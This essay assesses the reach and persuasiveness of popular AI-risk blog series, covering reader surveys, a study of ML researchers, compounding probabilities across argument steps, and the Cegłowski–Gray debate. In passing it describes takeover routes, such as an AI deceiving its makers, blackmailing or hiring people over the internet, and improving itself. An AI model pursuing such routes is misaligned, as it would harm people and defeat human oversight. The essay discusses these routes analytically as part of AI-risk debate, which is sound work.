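Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo could only predict what AI companies would do, but Dario Amodei, who wrote the two parts of *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September and November 2026, runs one of them, Anthropic. In the first essay he called on the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up. In the second he announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Readers can hold him to these promises, which they cannot do with a forecaster. But he was also preparing to sell shares in the company, and a reputation for caution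 may help with that. Smaller experiments continue during the training delay, which the AI Futures Project estimated would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days.

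## Who the series reached, and whether a long chain of steps should persuade

Amodei runs an AI company, so he could act on his own argument, while Urban, Karnofsky and Aschenbrenner could only try to persuade readers. They clearly had many readers, but there is much less evidence about what those readers came to believe.

### Shares, courses and famous fans

By the day Urban posted his second part, the first had about 22,000 shares on social media. An admirer guessed at the time that the shares meant hundreds of thousands of views. That may be right, but people can share a link without opening it, and neither number shows how many people read as far as the story of Turry. Republished copies and translations added more readers, but nobody knows how many.

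Organisations that worry about AI soon recommended the posts. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, promoted them in June 2015, when Guan (2015), in *Wait But Why*, called them a "perfect primer for the layperson". BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, includes an audio version of Urban's first part in a podcast of its core readings. BlueDot did not exist in 2015, so its choice of the post years later is better evidence of lasting use than a burst of shares. But people who sign up for a course on AI safety are usually already interested in the subject.

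Famous readers are weaker evidence. Knowledge at Wharton counts Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg among the fans of Urban's blog, but if both read the AI posts, they came away with opposite views. Musk has warned about AI for years, whereas Zuckerberg said in 2017 that people who drum up doomsday scenarios were being "pretty irresponsible".

Urban's mistakes spread along with his argument. In his Wharton talk, he replaced the man from 1750 with George Washington and Turry with a machine that makes paper clips, but he still gave 2060 as the median expert's date for superintelligence. That date was Urban's own guess, and the business school passed it on to its readers as expert opinion.

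Karnofsky cross-posted his series to the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong and explained it in long podcast interviews. Forum readers wrote some of the most useful criticism, but many of them had thought about AI risk before, so we can learn little about newcomers from their comments. Journalists paid attention to Aschenbrenner, and some officials probably did too. The congressional commission's call for a government AI project came five months after he published, but the timing doesn't show that he caused it.

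A few readers reported changing their minds. One had thought superintelligence unlikely, but probably fatal if it came. After reading Urban, this person thought it quite likely, and felt that even the happy outcomes looked like an awful way to organise society. Urban wanted the first change but had not argued for the second. However, people who comment under a link are not typical readers, and nobody knows whether the new belief lasted.

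Surveys of people in AI safety can show which works first drew them to the subject, but they miss everyone outside the field. Suppose a million people read a post and 300 of them end up working on AI safety. A survey of the field would make the post look very persuasive because it would leave out the other 999,700 readers.

A proper test would assign newcomers at random to read one of the series or something unrelated, ask them how likely they think various outcomes are, and ask again some months later. Nobody seems to have done this with any of the three. A test could also compare Urban's posts with a plain summary of the same argument to find out what the drawings and stories add.

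### What machine-learning researchers liked

The closest thing to such a test included one post from Cold Takes, and its readers were specialists. In *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, Gates and Burns (2022) randomly selected researchers who had published at three major machine-learning conferences and had them read or watch eight introductions to AI safety. About 28 researchers rated each introduction from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

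Cotra's guest post, with its story of the eight-year-old heir, came seventh, ahead of only a talk by Joe Carlsmith about AI systems that seek power. The researchers liked the opening posts of a blog series by Jacob Steinhardt, who works on machine learning himself, best, followed by Gates's own talk about interviews with around 100 AI researchers. They found Cotra's post about as informative as pieces by Stuart Russell and John Schulman, two well-known figures in the field, but agreed with it less. In written comments, researchers complained of philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on fear. They wanted empirical evidence and to hear from people who did AI research.

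With so few people, small differences in the ranking mean little. Steinhardt averaged 5.7 for liking and Gates 5.4. A commenter calculated that chance would produce a gap that large 29 per cent of the time if the two were equally popular. That figure is rough, because the commenter treated the scores as coming from two separate groups when the same people had rated both.

Everyone also received the texts in the same order, with Carlsmith's just before Cotra's, and could see who had written them. A commenter on Gates and Burns's post suggested swapping the authors' names to see whether researchers were reacting to an argument or to its author's standing. Gates agreed that standing seemed important but doubted there would be time or money to test it.

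A bigger limitation is that Gates and Burns did not ask whether anyone had changed their mind. Steinhardt's posts barely mention the danger, so a researcher could enjoy them and carry on as before. One commenter said that an article about something other than AI risk could have won.

Another reader thought that gentle texts might still work slowly, by getting people to think about related questions until they were ready for the alarming conclusion. This frightened a third reader, who replied that people should choose arguments because they are true, and that a technique for making an audience receptive works just as well for false ones. The worry applies to the blog series too, since Urban prepares readers with jokes about time travel and Karnofsky does so with his early posts on the galaxy and growth.

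The results don't show how Cotra's analogy of a child hiring a manager affects the people she wrote it for. A newcomer may remember only the analogy, while a researcher who trains neural networks every day has little need for it.

### Ten steps at nine in ten

Writers have a good reason to lead newcomers through many steps. In *Expecting Short Inferential Distances*, Yudkowsky argues that a clear explanation has to start from what the audience already accepts, and that if a writer makes a claim before supporting it, the audience just thinks the writer is crazy. Somebody who has never thought about AI may need ten steps where a researcher needs two, though each extra step is another place where the argument can fail.

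Suppose an argument has ten steps, and each is 90 per cent likely if all the earlier ones are true. The chance that they are all true is

0.9<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.35.

| Chance of each step, if the earlier ones are true | All of 5 steps | All of 10 steps | All of 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

A reader who agrees with every step may finish feeling sure, but even if each step is 90 per cent likely, a long argument is more likely to fail than to hold. How much this matters depends on how the reader uses the conclusion. A 35 per cent chance of catastrophe is an excellent reason to take precautions, though a poor one for announcing that the world will end. Karnofsky multiplied the probabilities of his own steps, got 15 to 30 per cent and thought that enough to worry about. Urban gives no sense of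 the odds for Turry's story, in which one doubtful event follows another.

Yudkowsky thinks people often misuse this kind of multiplication, and calls the mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. His example in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* is the forecaster Nate Silver, who listed six things Donald Trump had to do to win the 2016 Republican nomination and gave each a 50 per cent chance, for a combined chance of 1.6 per cent. Once Trump had passed four of the stages, Silver's figures implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the other two. Prediction markets put it at 74 per cent, and Trump won the nomination.

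Part of the trouble was that the later stages depended on the earlier ones. Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes Yudkowsky's guess that when Silver thought about the last stages, he probably still had in mind the weak candidate he had started with. A Trump who got that far would already have beaten expectations four times, and Silver should have rated his chances higher.

The steps in the AI series can support one another in the same way. Suppose someone gives AI a 50 per cent chance of automating research this century and a 50 per cent chance of causing global upheaval. Multiplying the two gives 25 per cent, which is too low because upheaval is much more likely if AI has automated research. If it is 90 per cent likely in that case, the chance of both is 45 per cent. Karnofsky avoided this error by giving the odds of each step on the assumption that the earlier steps had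 happened.

People also shy away from high numbers. According to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, the market price in late March 2016 implied roughly an 80 per cent chance that Trump would win enough delegates and a 90 per cent chance that he would then get through the convention. People who have read about overconfidence hesitate to say 90 per cent about politics or AI. If a reader never goes above that figure, a critic can make any claim look unlikely by splitting it into more steps. A step that is 90 per cent likely should split into two steps of about 95 per cent each. Someone who gives both 90 per cent has lowered the total to 81 per cent without learning anything.

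Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the right answer if those probabilities are right, but it covers only one route to disaster. AI might take control by deceiving its makers, or competing companies might gradually hand over control because doing so is profitable. If there were ten independent routes to disaster, each with a 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one happening would be 65 per cent.

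That invites the opposite mistake, because a writer who wants disaster to look likely can keep adding routes and give each a modest-sounding 10 per cent. If ten routes really deserve 1 per cent each, the total is less than 10 per cent. A single fact, such as AI systems turning out to be easy to correct, could also block several routes at once.

The series also include material that their arguments don't need. A reader can reject Urban's time traveller, his gray goo and Kurzweil's dates and still accept Urban's core case, much as Muehlhauser said of the claim about acceleration. Karnofsky's argument doesn't need digital people either. So counting posts or headings is a bad way to decide how many probabilities to multiply. But newcomers can't easily tell which steps the conclusion needs, and some will give up on the whole argument at a step it doesn't need.

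### Readers who drop out

The economist Philip Trammell described what happens when many people give up on an argument at different points. *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025) quotes the central passage of his essay of the same name. In Trammell's account, people come across an unusual claim, such as that AI safety research is the best use of charitable money, or that Sikhism is true, and hear a first argument for it. How compelling they find the argument depends partly on its real strength and partly on chance. The unimpressed leave, while the others raise their remaining objections, hear the replies and decide again.

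If 1,000 people start reading a ten-step argument and a tenth of those remaining drop out at each step, 349 end up believing the conclusion and 651 do not. Yet a believer can pick any sceptic, look at the step where that person stopped, and truthfully say that nine in ten of the people who got that far think the objection is wrong. The believers will feel that they have answered all their critics, although most of the people who began reading were not convinced.

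The 35 per cent in this example is the share of readers who accept the conclusion, not the probability that it is true. A sound argument will also lose 65 per cent of its audience if one in ten of the remaining readers misunderstands each step. The sceptics' majority therefore doesn't refute the series. But agreement among the people who finished is also poor evidence for it, because those who would have disagreed had already left.

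The Boing Boing reader who gave up on Urban's series when it reached genetic algorithms is a good example, since the argument hardly depends on them. The former Oxford researcher who found Karnofsky's series too vague used Trammell's point to defend sceptics whom believers accuse of not engaging.

Noosphere89 also quotes a darker version from the commenter 1a3orn. Fraudsters who write to strangers about a fortune in Nigeria may keep the story implausible on purpose, because anyone who still replies is likely to pay. Similarly, a movement whose first step puts sensible people off will face fewer objections to its later steps, even if nobody planned it. Karnofsky took this risk by opening with the settlement of the galaxy, because readers who found that ridiculous would not be there to criticize what he wrote about AI four posts later.

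Raemon, a LessWrong user, answered that critics had engaged with the arguments, but badly. Raemon had been slow to accept the case for AI risk, suspecting that clever people could make it sound right even if it was wrong. Raemon came to accept it over about four years, mainly because the replies, including some by Robin Hanson, did not seem to address the main points. This is a sensible test, since able opponents of a false argument should eventually produce a good rebuttal. However, as Trammell predicts, someone who has come to accept each step will tend to find the objections weak. Noosphere89 agreed that bad criticism is some evidence for an argument, but thought the filtering was so strong that people can learn only a limited amount from arguments.

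One way around this is to stop people from leaving. Trammell thinks that if you chose people at random and made them hear every argument, most would remain unpersuaded. Gates and Burns came close to running that experiment. They paid researchers to go through all eight introductions, even if they disliked the early ones, although researchers could still opt out by declining the invitation. They could have tested Trammell's prediction by adding a question about whether the researchers had changed their minds.

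In a later essay, *Ingroup Deference*, Trammell asks when it makes sense to trust a group with unusual beliefs. He starts from a theorem by the game theorist Robert Aumann. If two people begin with the same assumptions, and each knows that the other reasons perfectly, they cannot go on openly disagreeing, because each would treat the other's opinion as evidence and adjust their own. So when Yudkowsky and Zuckerberg disagree about AI for years, either they began from different assumptions or at least one of them doubts the other's reasoning.

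Trammell advises finding out how the group came by its belief. Outsiders have much more reason to move towards the group's view if its members started with ordinary views and changed their minds after doing research than if they held the unusual view from the beginning. Karnofsky does fairly well by this test, since he says he doubted the "most important century" idea for years. Urban also came to the subject as an outsider, but he changed his mind after a few weeks of reading, much of it by people who already believed.

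A commenter objected that people who were open to science-fiction ideas from the start may have been right, given how many of those ideas have come true. Trammell replied that everyone else can see that record too and has not been persuaded by it. In practice, though, newcomers seldom know a group's history and have to rely on what its members say about themselves.

### Cegłowski's talk and Gray's reply

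The web developer Maciej Cegłowski thought people should resist the argument even if they could not find the mistake in it. He gave a 45-minute talk in Zagreb on 29 October 2016, subtitled "The Idea That Eats Smart People", and put the text online as Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016). It criticized Bostrom's book, the main source for Urban's account of the danger. The talk spread through some of the same channels as Urban's posts. Boing Boing (2016), which had earlier linked to Urban, recommended it that December, and Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) recommended it again.

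Cegłowski begins with six premises: minds exist, brains are ordinary matter, minds far smarter than ours are possible, computers can still get much faster, an artificial mind would work at a computer's speed, and it would want to improve itself. In MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (January 2017), Matthew Gray praised this summary but corrected the last premise, noting that Bostrom claims only that self-improvement would help with many goals, not that every intelligent system would want it.

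Then Cegłowski tells a story much like Turry's. A team builds a robot to tell jokes, and the robot begins to help with its own redesign. Left alone over a weekend, it makes itself tens of thousands of times funnier than any human. On Monday it tells the researchers a joke and they die laughing, and soon everyone else dies the same way. Cegłowski says he wants to "vaccinate" his audience against the idea. His plot is almost as logical as Urban's, so much of what makes Turry frightening must come from the way Urban tells the story.

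The talk then divides into arguments about AI and arguments about the people who worry about it. Gray counted eleven of each and answered them one by one. These are some of the arguments about AI.

| Cegłowski's argument | Gray's reply |
|---|---|
| Stephen Hawking could not talk his cat into a carrier | People are easier to persuade, hire or blackmail than cats, and an internet connection is enough |
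| The Australian army failed to wipe out the emus in the 1930s | Repeated contests favour the cleverer side, and people now fight rats with traps, poison and birth control |
| A brain surgeon cannot get better by operating on his own brain | Software can install its own improvements or make a better copy |
| The cleverest person he knew lay around playing video games | Companies profit from systems that do more, and have no reason to build idle ones |
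| Children need years of contact with the world | A machine can collect experience from thousands of places at once |
| Chip designers on a desert island would need centuries to make a chip | One rack of computers could hold villages of Einsteins who share every insight |

Gray has the stronger argument on cats and brain surgery. AI agents now send messages, browse the web and write software without a body.

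His reply about childhood is weaker. He calculates that a doctor who sees 20 patients a day, 250 days a year, will have seen 100,000 after twenty years. Britain's health service sees about that many people in 3.6 hours, so a system trained on a year of its data would have the equivalent of 50,000 years of experience. The arithmetic is correct, but a system that learns from records can't ask a patient the question that the doctor forgot. AlphaGo had played millions of training games before its match with Lee Sedol, far more than a person could in a lifetime, though Gray thought the two had probably played about the same number. This shows how fast a machine can practise when the whole task can be simulated on a computer, and how much practice it may need.

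The desert island argument is stronger than Gray suggests. Chip designers stranded on an island would know how to make chips, but they couldn't make any without factories, suppliers and the work of millions of other people. A village of Einsteins would lack these too.

Cegłowski also says that programmers cannot even build a secure webcam, so he doubts they could give a self-improving machine the right values at the first attempt. If he is right, that is a reason to fear such a machine more, which helps the side he is mocking. Gray agrees that nobody should try to get everything right at once, and wants developers to build systems that have limited tasks and that people can correct.

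Cegłowski suspects that a complex mind would have complex aims, and that a machine obsessed with paper clips would probably write poems about them. Gray answers that a company can be very complicated and still aim only at profit. Any system that ranks its plans by the number of paper clips they produce will choose a factory over a poem, but this doesn't show that training would produce such a system.

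The rest of the talk is about what the idea does to its believers. Cegłowski calls it a religion for atheists, who build a God instead of assuming one. It comes with urgency, appeals for money and, by his count, four ways to become immortal. He says believers can excuse any present misery because trillions of future lives are at stake, and he compares this to the promises people heard under communism. He also says the people running the technology industry neglect surveillance and the other harms their systems already do. He thinks people who follow "a long chain of abstract reasoning" to a preposterous conclusion, and trust it, should not be running a culture.

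Parts of the blog series fit this description. Urban asks whether a superintelligent AI will be a nice God, and admits he would hate to die just before it cured death. Aschenbrenner writes that a few hundred people understand what is coming, which resembles the "comic-book ethics" Cegłowski complains of, in which a few lone heroes save the world.

Gray replies that none of this shows whether the claim is true. Religion and medicine both promise to heal the sick, and you have to look at their arguments and results to tell them apart. You can mock a clown whether he says that 2 + 2 is 4 or 5, but pointing out that his sum implies 0 = 1 works only against the clown who is wrong. Gray adds that people judging by appearances would have dismissed the crop scientist Norman Borlaug if he had predicted that he would save a billion lives, because hardly anybody in history could truthfully say that.

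Appearances can still be useful to someone who knows nothing else. If 99 in every 100 groups that announce the end of the world are wrong, that person should start by giving the next group about a 1 per cent chance of being right. Gray accepts that such evidence counts at first but thinks it loses its importance once you have heard good arguments, which is reasonable for anyone who can recognise a good argument.

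Scott Alexander doubts that people can rely on this ability, and Cegłowski builds on his essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (Slate Star Codex, 2019). In it, Alexander writes that he could out-argue the average uneducated person on most topics, and that experts could do the same to him. By Cegłowski's account, the young Alexander read one crackpot history after another and believed each, until he noticed that they contradicted one another. Alexander decided that it would be "a terrible idea" for people to believe whatever they could not refute. However, he did not conclude that fears about AI were baseless, and he later helped write *AI 2027*.

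Newcomers who have just read 23,000 words by Urban are in much the same position as the young Alexander, but they can do better if part of the case is testable. In 2016 Cegłowski called AI risk "string theory for computer programmers", meaning that it was fun to think about but couldn't be tested by experiment. Gray admitted that the difficulty of testing predictions was "a huge problem". Boing Boing repeated Cegłowski's line in 2026, but it was out of date by then because researchers were regularly running experiments on whether AI systems cheat or deceive.

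Cegłowski's opening story also supports checking the claim rather than judging the people who make it. In 1945 somebody at Los Alamos asked whether an atomic explosion could set fire to the nitrogen in the air. The physicists checked by calculation and found a comfortable margin of safety. They could trust the result because the laws of nuclear reactions were simple and well understood. Cegłowski thinks our understanding of minds is still at the stage of alchemy. If so, nobody can do the equivalent calculation for AI, and he has no more right to be confident than Bostrom.

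Gray finishes with five beliefs, and says that giving up any of them would make him much more sympathetic to Cegłowski. He believes that a system can grow in power without growing in kindness, and that more computing ability brings more power. He thinks AI could improve itself in a loop, with doubling times closer to weeks than to years. He expects companies to have strong reasons to build agents that pursue goals independently, and he believes it is easier to build a general problem-solver without empathy than with it. He was right about the companies, which now compete to sell such agents. The length of software task that AI can complete has so far been doubling over months, not weeks. A newcomer can see from a short list like Gray's which facts would weaken the case. Karnofsky's two "Weak point" posts are the closest thing to it in the three series.
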